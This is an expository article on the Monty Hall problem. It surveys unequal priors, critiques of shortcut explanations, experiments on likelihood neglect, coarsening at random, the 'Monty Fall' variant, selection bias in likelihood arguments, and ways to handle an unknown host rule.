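*Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited* lists equal priors among the assumptions missing from the usual statement of the problem, and extends the notation of Morgan and his colleagues to unequal priors. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the priors for Doors 1 and 2. After the informed host opens Door 3, the probability that the car is behind Door 2 is *p*₂/(*p*₂ + *q* × *p*₁). Switching is therefore better when *p*₂ is greater than *q* × *p*₁, and staying is better when *p*₂ is smaller.

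The table shows four sets of priors for a host who tosses a coin when he has a choice. The likelihood ratio of Door 2 to Door 1 is 2 in every row.

| Priors for Doors 1, 2 and 3 | Prior odds, Door 2 to Door 1 | Posterior odds, Door 2 to Door 1 | Chance of winning by switching | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 2/3 | Switch |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 1 | 1/2 | Neither |
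| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 0.4 | Stay |
| 1/3, 2/15, 8/15 | 2 to 5 | 4 to 5 | 4/9 | Stay |

With priors of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for Doors 1, 2 and 3, opening Door 3 raises Door 2's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 and leaves Door 1's at 0.6. A contestant who looked only at the likelihoods would switch and lose three times in five.

The last row of the table is Fallis and Lewis's "Unequal Monty" case. The first pick has a probability of 1/3, and the other two doors have unequal probabilities that sum to 2/3. When the host opens Door 3, Door 1's probability rises from 1/3 to 5/9. Fallis and Lewis use the case to correct the mathematician Jason Rosenhouse, who wrote in a 2009 book on the puzzle that the host's action leaves the first pick's probability unchanged even when the priors are unequal. The first pick's probability does stay the same in the first three rows, where the host tosses a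 coin and Doors 2 and 3 are equally probable. In general, only the average of that probability over the doors he might open stays the same.

Fallis and Lewis do agree with Rosenhouse that when the priors are unequal, the best strategy is to pick the least probable door first and then switch. With priors of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, a contestant who starts with Door 2 or 3 and switches wins with probability 0.8, while one who starts with Door 1 wins with probability at most 0.6. Picking Door 1 is therefore a mistake, but a contestant who has already picked it still needs to know whether to stay.

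Pawitan returned to the puzzle in a 2024 book with Youngjo Lee. They make no assumption about the priors and conclude that switching is better. Fallis and Lewis object here too, saying that this does not follow. They are right if the conclusion is supposed to hold whatever the contestant knows about the car. Pawitan's original setting is harder to refute this way, because his contestant knows nothing about where the car is, and someone who has learned that the producers favour Door 1 no longer fits that description. A Bayesian would say that a contestant who knows nothing should give the doors equal priors.

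### Does ignorance make the doors equally probable?

Gill sets out the Bayesian's reasoning, although he prefers a different approach. In Whitaker's letter, the contestant picks a door, "say" Door 1, so the numbers seem to be only labels. If the contestant knows nothing that distinguishes the doors, renumbering them does not change the problem and should not change the probabilities, so the probabilities must be equal. By the same reasoning, if both other doors hide goats, the contestant's degree of belief that the host would open Door 3 is 1/2. The posterior probability of Door 2 is then 2/3, and the Bayesian would bet on it at 2 to 1, just as if the producers had thrown a fair die and the host had tossed a fair coin.

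This argument is more careful than the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities are equally probable when there is no reason to favour any of them. Renumbering the doors does not support giving "my first pick is right" and "my first pick is wrong" a probability of 1/2 each, as someone could by applying that rule, because "wrong" covers two doors and "right" covers only one. It also does not support equal probabilities for the two closed doors once the informed host has opened Door 3. He could have opened Door 2 but was not allowed to open Door 1, so swapping the labels of those doors would change the problem. Fallis and Lewis describe the popular answer of one-half as a mistaken use of the principle of indifference.

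Equal priors and an even choice by the host are the kind of added assumption that Gill criticized as "solution driven science". In *The Three Doors Problem...-s*, Gill (2010) adds that students learn to guess the required assumptions from cue words such as "indistinguishable" and "unknown". He thinks a good modeler should begin with what is known about the show and ask which assumptions it supports. He imagines having inside information that the producers hide the car at random every week, so that no contestant can predict its location, while the host decides on the spur of the moment which door to open. Proposition 2 would then be enough, and there would be no need to invent a value for *q*. Without such information, Gill advises picking the first door at random and then switching, which is also the best strategy in game theory.

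Gill also insists that the result of a calculation is the same kind of probability as its inputs. If the 1/3 for each door expresses the contestant's ignorance, so does the 2/3 for Door 2. It does not predict how often switching would win after Door 3 opens if the show ran for years. A contestant may strongly suspect that the producers favour one door but have no idea which, and so give each door 1/3 while expecting the car to be behind one door more often than the others. A frequentist in the same position would say that the conditional probability is unknown.

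If a contestant has to choose now and can't tell the doors apart, the renumbering argument seems a good reason for equal priors, since any others would favour a door arbitrarily. Gill's criticism applies to people who then treat the 2/3 as a fact about the show. It also matters when the contestant knows a little, for example that the largest door is the easiest to get a car through. The doors are then no longer symmetric, and the contestant needs evidence about the show to decide how far to move the priors.

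### Shortcuts to two-thirds

Most people first see the puzzle explained with a shorter argument than Bayes's theorem. Fallis and Lewis list more than twenty books, articles and videos that, in their view, reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The list includes works by Martin Gardner and by Rosenthal, who called one of these arguments "shaky" in 2008 and used it himself in 2009. They sort the reasoning into three arguments and test each on variations of the game in which everything the argument relies on is still true.

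One of the arguments comes from Wi-Phi, a collection of educational videos. The first pick has a 1/3 chance of being right, so the other two doors have a 2/3 chance between them. According to the argument, the contestant learns nothing about the first pick when the host opens another door, because the host is not allowed to open the contestant's. The first pick's chance therefore stays at 1/3, and the other closed door now has the whole 2/3. But the forgetful host, whom Fallis and Lewis call "Random Monty", never opens the contestant's door either, and the first pick's chance rises to 1/2 when he happens to open a door without the car. The rule against opening the contestant's door therefore can't be enough to keep the chance at 1/3. Fallis and Lewis illustrate the mistake with an everyday example. Your keys are in your pockets, in your backpack or out in your car, and you are too tired to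 search the car. If you find that they are not in your pockets, it becomes more probable that they are in the car, even though you could not have found them there.

Gardner and several others give a better reason for keeping the first pick's chance at 1/3, which is that the contestant knew all along that the host would show a goat. This reason does not apply to Random Monty, who might have shown the car. However, the contestant did not know *which* door the host would open, and his choice of door can be informative. When Lazy Monty opens Door 3, the first pick's chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and when he opens Door 2, it falls to 0. When Unequal Monty opens Door 3, it rises to 5/9.

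The remaining argument, which Fallis and Lewis call the "Probability Swap", starts from Gill's Proposition 1: switching wins whenever staying would lose, so always switching wins two games in three. It then concludes that the contestant should switch now that Door 3 is open. Lazy Monty and Unequal Monty are counterexamples to this last step. Always switching wins two-thirds of the games with either host, but switching after the host opens Door 3 wins only 1/2 of the time with Lazy Monty and 4/9 with Unequal Monty. Fallis and Lewis compare the mistake to betting on a boxing champion who wins most of his fights, after learning that he has failed today's medical examination.

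People who doubt these arguments are often told to play the game a few hundred times and count the wins. The count answers the contestant's question only if it is limited to games that match the contestant's situation. Fallis and Lewis simulated 100,000 games of Unequal Monty, with a random first pick in each. Switching won 66.8 per cent of all the games, but in the 9,875 games where the contestant picked Door 1 and the host opened Door 3, switching won 44.4 per cent and staying won 55.6 per cent.

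Fallis and Lewis reject the defence that the shortcuts are incomplete rather than invalid because everyone knows they are about the standard game. The missing steps are long, supplying them usually takes Bayes's theorem or something equivalent, and few viewers of a short video will have worked through them. Fallis and Lewis do find a way to repair the Probability Swap. If the contestant cannot tell Doors 2 and 3 apart beforehand, whichever one the host opens gives the same information about switching. The contestant may as well decide in advance, and the Probability Swap is sound for a decision made in advance. Fallis and Lewis say they know of nobody else who has explicitly made this argument, but it is very close to the proof by symmetry that Gill published in 2010.

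In place of the shortcuts, Fallis and Lewis recommend comparing the likelihoods, which they call the "Favoring Procedure". If the hypothesis the evidence favours started out at least as probable as any other, it is now the most probable. This rule gives the answer in the standard game but not in Unequal Monty, where the evidence favours a door that started out less probable than the first pick. For such cases they use Bayes's theorem, stated in simpler words.

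### People who know the likelihoods and do not use them

The Favoring Procedure helps only if people draw the right conclusion once they know the likelihoods. John Wilcox of Columbia University tested whether they do in *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach*. He used Amazon's Mechanical Turk to recruit US adults who said they had never heard of the puzzle, and compared two groups of 50. Everyone read the standard problem and stated how probable it was that the host would open the door he did, first if the car was behind the contestant's door and then if it was behind the other closed door. They then gave the probability that the car was behind each door. Wilcox counted people as neglecting the likelihoods if they correctly answered 50 and 100 per cent to the first two questions but did not rate the other closed door as more probable than the contestant's door.

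One group had first been trained in a method he calls *mental simulations*. The method is to imagine 30 games, with the car behind each door in ten of them. The host opens Door 3 in five of the ten games with the car behind Door 1, in all ten with the car behind Door 2, and in none with the car behind Door 3. Door 3 is therefore open in 15 games, and the car is behind Door 2 in ten of those, or two-thirds. The training used a problem about four prisoners, so that nobody could copy its answer.

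| Number of participants who | With training (50) | Without training (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave both likelihoods correctly | 32 | 42 |
| Neglected the likelihoods | 13 | 40 |
| Gave the correct probabilities, 1/3 and 2/3 | 16 | 0 |
| Chose to switch | 26 | 4 |

Of the 42 untrained people who knew the likelihoods, 40 failed to use them. Wilcox concludes that people get the puzzle wrong because they neglect the likelihoods, and that the experiment falsified the rival explanation that people are unaware of the likelihoods. The experiment does show that knowing the likelihoods is not enough to get the puzzle right. But its questions made everyone work them out. People who hear the puzzle outside the experiment may never think about the likelihoods, so unawareness could still explain some of their errors.

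The training helped, though about two-thirds of the people who received it still gave wrong probabilities. Of the 124 people who started the version with training, 28 dropped out, compared with 8 of the 108 who started the other version. Those who stayed may have been better at such problems, which may explain part of the training's apparent success. Wilcox also acknowledges that some participants may have looked up the answer.

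His second experiment used a host with *q* = 1/10. When this host opens Door 3, the correct probability that the car is behind Door 2 is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Of the four groups of 25, three first saw the standard problem with an explanation of its answer, and the fourth saw only the new problem. One explanation was the method of mental simulations. Another listed the possible arrangements of car and goats and counted how often switching wins. The third was essentially the shortcut that moves the whole 2/3 to the other closed door.

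Nine of the 25 people who had seen the mental simulations chose the correct probabilities for both doors, compared with one person in each of the other groups. Twelve people in each of the two groups that had seen another explanation gave 1/3 and 2/3, the answer to the standard problem, but nobody in the group without an explanation did. The groups are small, but the result supports Fallis and Lewis's worry that people who learn a shortcut will keep using it where it fails. Six of those who had seen the mental simulations made the same mistake, and the difference between 6 and 12 is too small to rule out chance.

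If people neglect the likelihoods, an answer of 50 per cent could mean that they give any two remaining options equal chances, or that they think nothing has changed between two doors that began equal. Burns (2017), in *Equiprobability principle or "no change" principle?*, separated these explanations by using unequal priors. He told students at the University of Sydney that the door they picked first had a 30 per cent chance of hiding the car and the other doors 60 and 10 per cent. Switching wins with probability 0.8 when the host leaves the 60 per cent door closed and 0.4 when he leaves the 10 per cent door closed, so staying is better in the second case.

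Most of the 266 students whose choices Burns analysed chose well. In the first case 99 of 115 switched, and in the second 101 of 151 stayed. But only four gave the correct probability of winning by switching. While 14 per cent answered 50 per cent, about half gave answers consistent with nothing having changed. Some of these repeated the door's prior. Others kept the two closed doors in their original ratio, which gives 67 per cent for the 60 per cent door and 25 per cent for the 10 per cent door. The 67 per cent answers are hard to interpret, because 34 students also gave roughly that figure when the 10 per cent door was left, where it makes no sense. Burns suspects that some of them remembered the two-thirds from the standard puzzle. The 25 per cent answers are easier to interpret. A student who keeps the original ratio has used the priors correctly but treated the likelihood ratio as 1,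 as if the host had forgotten where the car was.

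## When the way a fact was revealed can be ignored

Burns's students who kept the two closed doors in their original ratio used the fact that there is a goat behind Door 3, but not the event that revealed it, which was the host opening Door 3. The host can reveal a goat behind Door 3 only if there is one, but a goat can be there without being revealed, because the informed host may open Door 2 instead when both doors have goats behind them.

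In the standard game, there is a goat behind Door 3 in two-thirds of games, but the host opens Door 3 in only half of all games. In the remaining sixth, the car is behind Door 1 and the host opens Door 2. The car is behind Doors 1 and 2 equally often among all games with a goat behind Door 3, but it is behind Door 2 twice as often as behind Door 1 among the games where the host opens Door 3.

With the forgetful host, a contestant who uses only the fact that there is a goat behind Door 3 gets the right answer. The host opens Door 3 and shows a goat in one-third of all games, which is half of the games with a goat there. In the other half he opens Door 2, and the car is behind Door 1 as often as it is behind Door 2.

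### Two sets of possibilities

Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, trace the difference to the set of possibilities that a person assigns probabilities to. The *naive space* for this game contains only the three possible locations of the car. The *sophisticated space* contains complete histories of the game, each giving the car's location and what the host then does. With the informed host, four histories are possible if the contestant has picked Door 1. As before, *q* is the probability that he opens Door 3 when the car is behind Door 1.

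| Car's location | Host opens | Probability with equal priors |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 | (1 − *q*)/3 |
| Door 1 | Door 3 | *q*/3 |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | 1/3 |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | 1/3 |

Suppose the host opens Door 3. In the naive space, the contestant can only cross out Door 3 and rescale the other two probabilities, which gives 1/2 each. Grünwald and Halpern call this *naive conditioning*. In the sophisticated space, the contestant crosses out the two histories in which the host opens Door 2. The remaining histories have probabilities of *q*/3 and 1/3, so the car is behind Door 2 with probability 1/(1 + *q*), or 2/3 when *q* is 1/2. Both calculations follow the rules of probability, but the naive space gives the wrong answer because it does not record which door the host opens when the car is behind Door 1.

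According to Grünwald and Halpern, the problem does not depend on whether one is a frequentist or a Bayesian. The probabilities in the table can be a contestant's degrees of belief about the car and the host, or frequencies recorded over many weeks of the show. A frequentist who recorded only how often the car was behind each door would make the same mistake as a Bayesian with beliefs only about the doors.

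The naive space is still attractive because the sophisticated one can be very large and needs probabilities that people often do not have, such as *q*. Grünwald and Halpern imagine a computer that tracks which of 100 people have a disease. The naive space already contains 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. If the computer is then told that at least seven people are ill, the sophisticated space also requires, for each combination, the probability that the informant would say this rather than something else true. It would therefore help to know when the naive space is enough.

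### Coarsening at random

Statisticians face the same question when their data are incomplete. A *coarsened* observation gives only a set of values that contains the true one. The host who shows a goat behind Door 3 coarsens the car's location to "Door 1 or Door 2". In 1991 Daniel Heitjan and Donald Rubin identified the condition under which an analyst can ignore how the set came about, and called it *coarsening at random* (CAR). A coarsened observation satisfies CAR if it is equally probable whichever value in the set is the true one.

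Gill, van der Laan and Robins (1997), in *Coarsening at random*, studied the condition in detail, and Grünwald and Halpern take their central theorem from this work. For the report "Door 1 or Door 2", the theorem says that these four statements are equivalent:

- Naive conditioning gives the correct probabilities after the report.
- Once we know that the car is behind Door 1 or Door 2, learning that the host made this report tells us nothing more about which of them it is.
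- The report is as probable when the car is behind Door 1 as it is on average over Doors 1 and 2, and the same is true of Door 2.
- The report is as probable when the car is behind Door 1 as when it is behind Door 2.

The odds form of Bayes's theorem shows why the first and last statements are equivalent. Naive conditioning leaves the odds between Doors 1 and 2 unchanged, while Bayes's theorem multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, so the results agree exactly when the ratio is 1. One can therefore check the condition from the likelihoods alone, without a prior for the car's location. For a likelihoodist, a report that satisfies CAR rules out some doors and favours none of the remaining doors over another.

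This matters to statisticians who analyze medical trials. Grünwald and Halpern describe a trial that measures each patient's blood pressure before and after a course of a drug. Some patients drop out, so the analyst knows nothing about how their blood pressure changed. CAR holds if dropping out is equally probable whatever the change would have been. The analyst can then estimate the drug's effect from the patients who stayed. But if patients are more likely to leave when the drug does not work for them, this estimate will overstate its effect. Grünwald and Halpern mention a real study in which physicians judged that the drug affected the dropouts very differently from the other patients.

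### Checking the hosts

The table gives the likelihoods of the two closed doors when a host has shown a goat. CAR holds for a report if the two numbers in its cell are equal.

| Host | Opens Door 3: Doors 1 and 2 | Opens Door 2: Doors 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Informed, *q* = 1/2 | 1/2 and 1 | 1/2 and 1 |
| Informed, *q* = 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

The forgetful host satisfies CAR whichever door he opens. If he reveals the car, CAR holds trivially, because only one location is compatible with what he shows. CAR also holds if he favours one door. If he opened Door 3 in 70 per cent of games wherever the car was, the likelihood of his revealing a goat there would be 0.7 whether the car was behind Door 1 or Door 2. Grünwald and Halpern describe a general mechanism in which an experimenter picks one of several sensors at random and reports what it detects.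 Here the sensors are opening Door 2 and opening Door 3, and the host chooses between them without regard to the car.

The informed host who tosses a coin does not satisfy CAR, whichever door he opens. When *q* is 1, as with Lazy Monty, who opens Door 3 whenever he can, CAR holds if he opens Door 3 but not if he opens Door 2. With equal priors, naive conditioning gives the two closed doors even chances in both cases. This is right if he opens Door 3, but if he opens Door 2, the car is certain to be behind Door 3. A contestant who then assumed even chances and stayed with Door 1 would always lose.

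An informed host cannot satisfy CAR with both doors unless it is already certain that the car is behind Door 1 or certain that it is not. He must open Door 3 when the car is behind Door 2, so opening Door 3 satisfies CAR only if he also always opens it when the car is behind Door 1. Likewise, opening Door 2 satisfies CAR only if he always opens Door 2 when the car is behind Door 1, and he cannot do both.

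*Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (Jaeger, 2005) gives a test that leads to this conclusion without numbers. The test compares which of the host's possible reports would be true for each location of the car. If every report that is true for one location is also true for another, and the other location has additional true reports, CAR cannot hold for every report. When the car is behind Door 2, only "Door 1 or Door 2" is true. When it is behind Door 1, both that report and "Door 1 or Door 3" are true, so the informed host fails the test.

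To justify naive conditioning, a contestant who has just seen Lazy Monty open Door 3 needs CAR only for that report. Anyone who recommends naive conditioning as a policy, whichever door Monty opens, needs it for both possible reports. Jaeger considers the single-report condition more natural for Bayesians, and says that frequentists require CAR for every report.

A viewer who never learns where the car was cannot tell from the open doors whether CAR holds. Gill and colleagues proved that when the set of possibilities is finite, the data always fit some mechanism that satisfies CAR, and they summed this up as "CAR is everything". Suppose the contestant always picks Door 1, and the host shows a goat behind Door 3 in half of the games and behind Door 2 in the other half. The standard game produces this record, but so would a show that satisfies CAR, in which the car is always behind Door 1 and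 the host tosses a coin to choose which door to open. Grünwald and Halpern reply that "sometimes CAR is nothing". A viewer who thinks the car might be behind any of the doors has already ruled out every show that could satisfy CAR, even though the open doors are consistent with one.

### A host who knows and a contestant who forgets

The question *Parade* printed in 1990 was not in Craig Whitaker's own words. Gill quotes the original letter, which came to light only in 2010. Whitaker had worked out two situations, depending on whether Monty knows what is behind the doors, and had found that switching is an advantage in one but not the other. The cases of the informed and forgetful hosts confirm this, but they can also give the impression that the host's knowledge is what matters.

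In Jaeger's counterexample, the contestant has settled on Door 1 but has not yet said so. To make the choice a little easier, the host opens Door 3 and shows a goat. He knows where the car is and tossed a fair coin to choose between the two doors with goats. Since he does not know the contestant's pick, he might have opened Door 1.

| Car's location | Host opens Door 1 | Host opens Door 2 | Host opens Door 3 |
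|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Door 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Door 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

When he opens Door 3, the likelihoods of Doors 1, 2 and 3 are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, the same as with the forgetful host. CAR holds, and switching is no better than staying if the priors are equal. The only change from the standard game is that the host may now open the contestant's door. In the standard game, he always leaves Door 1 closed, but he leaves Door 2 closed only half the time when the car is behind Door 1. Here he treats the two doors alike. Gill and colleagues had already pointed out that a mechanism can satisfy CAR even when it depends on information about the truth that the observer does not receive.

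CAR holds for this host only if he is equally likely to open either of the two doors with goats. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the probabilities that he opens Doors 1, 2 and 3, each given that the door has a goat. CAR requires each probability to be the same whichever of the other two doors hides the car. Since he always opens one of the two doors with goats, *b* + *c*, *a* + *c* and *a* + *b* must all equal 1, and the only solution is 1/2 for each. Suppose instead that he opens the higher-numbered of the two doors nine times in ten. Opening Door 3 still favours neither of the closed doors, but opening Door 2 favours Door 3 over Door 1 by 9 to 1. The forgetful host's preference for a door, however strong, has no such effect.

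For this reason Jaeger calls mechanisms like this one fragile, and argues that the most reasonable mechanisms are those that, like the forgetful host's, do not depend on the true state at all. Gill and Grünwald, in *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening At Random*, object that a fair coin is natural and robust, and that using one is not fine-tuning. Yet they agree with Jaeger that mechanisms of this kind will be very rare in practice. Fair coins are easy to find, but a host who picks a door on the spur of the moment is not using one. If he knows where the car is, the fact that he could have opened my door too is not enough to justify even chances.

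The standard game itself can satisfy CAR if the contestant's memory is bad enough. Gill and Grünwald, in *Algorithmic + Geometric characterization of CAR (Coarsening at Random)*, refer to a "forgetful quizplayer", who sees which two doors are still closed but no longer knows which of them was the first pick. Suppose the pick was random, the informed host tosses a coin when he has a choice, and Doors 1 and 2 are the ones still closed. If the car is behind Door 1, there are two ways this could have happened:

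- The contestant picked Door 1 and the coin sent the host to Door 3, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.
- The contestant picked Door 2, so the host had to open Door 3, which has a probability of 1/3.

These add up to 1/2. The likelihood for a car behind Door 2 is also 1/2, by the same calculation with the two doors swapped. A viewer who turns on the television after the host has opened Door 3 is in the same position, and is right to think that the chances are even. The contestant sees the same open door but remembers picking Door 1, and so should switch.

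For Gill, the data include the different roles of the two closed doors, one that the contestant chose and one that the host left closed. "We have to model the data-generating mechanism as well as the data", he writes. That mechanism includes the host's knowledge, but also the contestant's pick and whether the host has to respect it.

### Falling on a banana peel

In Rosenthal's "Monty Fall" puzzle, the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally opens a door. To get his answer of even chances, Rosenthal supposes that the contestant picks Door 1 and the host falls against Door 3. The probability that there is no car behind Door 3 is 1 if the car is behind Door 1 or Door 2, and 0 if it is behind Door 3.

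In *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls*, Pynes argues that switching wins two times in three here as well. He says the original problem depends on the assumption that the host always shows a losing door other than the contestant's, and he thinks Rosenthal has built the same assumption into the fall. On his reading, the fall never reveals the car, so if the first pick is wrong, the host can fall against only one door, the same one an informed host would have to open.

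We can test this by counting outcomes in 600 imaginary games. The contestant always picks Door 1, the car is behind each door 200 times, and the host falls against Door 2 as often as Door 3, wherever the car is.

| Car's location | Falls against Door 2 | Falls against Door 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 100 (goat) | 100 (goat) |
| Door 2 | 100 (car) | 100 (goat) |
| Door 3 | 100 (goat) | 100 (car) |

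The host falls against Door 3 and shows a goat in 200 games. The car is behind Door 1 in 100 of them and behind Door 2 in the other 100, as Rosenthal says. For Pynes to be right, the host would have to fall against Door 3 in all 200 games with the car behind Door 2, but in only half of those with the car behind Door 1. That would require the car's location to influence which way he falls, and nothing in the story suggests it does. Pynes treats a description of one fall, which did not reveal the car, as a rule about every fall.

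He would be right if the show were recorded and the producers refilmed any fall that revealed the car. They would close the door, leave the car where it was and film the fall again until the host revealed a goat, and the contestant would see only the final take. The 100 games in which the host fell against Door 2 and revealed the car would then end with a goat behind Door 3, and switching would win two times in three. But if the producers instead abandoned the spoiled game, hid the car again and started a new one, the chances would be even, though the broadcast could look exactly the same.

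Pynes does accept even chances for a version he calls "Monty Fall*", in which the host may fall against any of the three doors and may reveal the car. His calculation assumes that the fall will certainly reveal a goat if the first pick was right, and will do so with probability 1/2 if it was wrong. Those probabilities are correct if the host falls against one of the two doors the contestant did not pick, which is the case Rosenthal described. If he can fall against any of the three, he will sometimes open the contestant's door and reveal the car, so a correct first pick does not guarantee a goat.

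### Fishing with the wrong net

The same problem arises whenever the method of collecting evidence limits what can be found. The astronomer Arthur Eddington illustrated it with a fishing net. *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* (Kotzen 2012) discusses a version in which someone wants to know whether a pond contains mostly large fish or mostly small ones. Each throw of the net catches exactly one fish, and the first is large. Suppose that nine in ten fish are large under the first hypothesis and one in ten under the second. If the net were equally likely to catch any fish, this catch would favour "mostly large" by 9 to 1. But the holes in the net are too big to hold a small fish, so the catch was going to be large whichever hypothesis was true, and it favours neither.

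Many philosophers conclude that one should treat the facts about the method as given. Let E be the evidence, I the information about how it was collected and H a hypothesis. On this view, one should compare hypotheses by P(E | H and I), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and the method was as described. With the large-holed net, this probability is 1 for both hypotheses, so the evidence favors neither, which is the right answer.

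Kotzen shows that the rule fails when the method depends on the truth. Suppose a research assistant knows what is in the pond and wants the catch to be typical of the pond. The assistant brings a large-holed net if most of the fish are large, and a fine one if most are small. You know this, you receive the large-holed net, and you catch a large fish. Given that net, a large fish was certain under both hypotheses, so the rule implies that you have learned nothing, even though you can infer from the assistant's choice of net that most of the fish are large.

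Kotzen's remedy is to treat the information about the method as one more piece of evidence. The likelihood to compare is the probability of the evidence and the method together:

P(E and I | H) = P(E | H and I) × P(I | H)

If the method does not depend on which hypothesis is true, the last factor is the same for both hypotheses and does not change the result in Eddington's original case. In the case with the assistant, that factor is 1 for "mostly large" and 0 for "mostly small".

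This also removes a difficulty about how much to include in I. One fact about the method is that it produced a large fish. If we took that fact as given, the probability of a large fish would be 1 under every hypothesis, even with a fine net, and no evidence could ever favour one hypothesis over another. Under Kotzen's rule, including the fact in I as well as in E changes nothing, because the probability that E and E both happen is just the probability of E.

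Kotzen mainly targets an objection to the argument that, because the constants of physics allow life, a designer must have set them. The objection is that we could not have observed constants that rule out life. Kotzen compares this with a prisoner who survives a firing squad. The prisoner could not have observed being dead either, but surviving still seems to be evidence that the marksmen missed on purpose. A critic who takes it as given that the prisoner is alive to observe anything has to deny this. Kotzen grants that a determined critic could do so, and he claims only that this objection fails, not that the argument for a designer succeeds.

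Applying Kotzen's rule to the doors shows where two wrong answers come from. In each row of the table, the contestant has picked Door 1, and Door 3 is open with a goat behind it. The cells give the probability that the car is behind Door 1, followed by the probability that it is behind Door 2.

| Host | I, the fact taken as given | E, the remaining evidence | P(E given H and I) | P(I given H) | Product |
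|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, *q* = 1/2 | He opens Door 3 | It has a goat | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1 | 1/2 and 1 |
| Falls at random | He falls against Door 3 | It has a goat | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Falls at random | The fall shows a goat | The door is Door 3 | 1/2 and 1 | 1 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The second row is Rosenthal's calculation. He takes the fall against Door 3 as given, which is safe because the host is equally likely to fall that way wherever the car is. Doing the same with the informed host, as in the first row, gives a ratio of 1 and the popular answer of one-half, but it wrongly treats the host's choice of Door 3 as unrelated to the car. The third row leads to Pynes's answer. Taking it as given that the fall shows a goat gives a ratio of 2 in favour of switching, but ignores that the fall was twice as likely to show a goat if the car was behind Door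 1.

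## What to infer when the host's rule is unknown

Every calculation so far has assumed a definite rule for the host. Rosenthal and Pynes reached different answers about the same fall because they assumed different rules, and a contestant may be no surer of the rule than they were. The contestant only wants to know where the car is, but the probability of the host's action also depends on the host's rule. Statisticians call this kind of unknown a *nuisance parameter*.

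Suppose the contestant knows that the host knows where the car is, but does not know *q*, the probability that the host opens Door 3 when the car is behind Door 1. After the host opens Door 3, the likelihoods of Doors 1, 2 and 3 are *q*, 1 and 0, so the ratio between the two closed doors depends on *q*. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) describes two common ways to remove a nuisance parameter such as *q*. A door's *profile likelihood* is its likelihood at the value of *q* that makes the data most probable. Its *integrated likelihood* is a weighted average of its likelihood over all values of *q*, so the contestant must choose the weights. A more cautious contestant can instead make the choice that does best against the least favourable rule the host might have.

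### A host whose preference is unknown

If the car is behind Door 1, the data are most probable when *q* is 1, because a host who opens Door 3 whenever he can was certain to open it. Door 1's profile likelihood is therefore 1. Door 2's likelihood is 1 whatever *q* is, so the profile likelihood favours neither door. But the ordinary likelihood ratio of Door 2 to Door 1, 1/*q*, is never below 1, so a contestant with equal priors never lowers the chance of winning by switching.

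The profile likelihood misses this because it compares Door 2 with Door 1 at the value of *q* most favorable to Door 1. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* notes that profiling never penalizes a hypothesis for an unsuitable value of the nuisance parameter. In this game, that favors Door 1 too much. If the host had opened Door 2, Door 1's profile likelihood would again have been 1, this time with *q* = 0. Whichever door the host opens, profiling sets *q* so that he was certain to open it if the first pick was right. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns more generally that a nuisance parameter may absorb the contrast that the investigator wants to measure.

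Averaging gives a different result. If the average of *q* under the contestant's weights is *m*, the integrated likelihood of Door 1 is *m* and the ratio of Door 2 to Door 1 is 1/*m*. If the weights are symmetric between the two doors the host might open, *m* is 1/2 and the ratio is 2, so the answer for a single game is the same as for a host who tosses a coin. For example, the contestant might spread the weight evenly from 0 to 1, or put half of it on a host who always prefers Door 2 and half on one who always prefers Door 3.

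Berger, Liseo and Wolpert (1999), in *Integrated likelihood methods for eliminating nuisance parameters*, argue that integrated likelihoods deserve study as more than a by-product of Bayesian analysis. A contestant can average over *q* without assigning probabilities to the car's location. This is a smaller concession than a prior for the doors, but it makes the ratio of 2 depend partly on what the contestant believes about the host. Pawitan avoids the question by assuming an even choice and says that without this assumption there is "no neat solution".

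*Prize insights in probability, and one goat of a recycled error* (2010), a review of Rosenhouse's book on the puzzle, defends assigning equal probabilities to the host's two options with an argument that E. T. Jaynes published in 1968. If the host has to choose between two goats many times, there are far more ways for him to open the two doors about equally often than to open the same one nearly every time. In ten choices, for example, 252 sequences contain five openings of each door, but only one consists entirely of Door 3. On this view, a solver who knows nothing about the host's preference can use a probability of 1/2 for each door he could open, even if the puzzle does not say that he chooses at random.

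The counting gives every sequence the same weight, so it can't show that real hosts lack preferences. If one door had a stiff latch, for example, a host would not produce the sequences equally often. But the contestant only needs *q* to average 1/2, and not knowing which door the host prefers is enough for that.

### Averaging the wrong quantity

J. P. Morgan and three colleagues made a mistake with this average in the 1991 paper that rebuked vos Savant. They wanted the chance of winning by switching for a contestant who gives every value of *q* the same weight. When *q* is known, the chance after Door 3 opens is 1/(1 + *q*), so they averaged that:

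∫₀¹ 1/(1 + *q*) d*q* = ln 2 ≈ 0.693

The correct answer is 2/3. Hogbin, in *Morgan Criticism*, explains that they used the weights from before the host acted. A host with a high *q* opens Door 3 more often, so seeing it open should shift the weights towards high values. With equal priors for the doors, a host with a given *q* opens Door 3 with probability (1 + *q*)/3. The average of this over all values of *q* is 1/2, so by Bayes's theorem the new weight is (1 + *q*)/3 divided by 1/2, or 2(1 + *q*)/3. The average then becomes

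∫₀¹ 1/(1 + *q*) × 2(1 + *q*)/3 d*q* = 2/3

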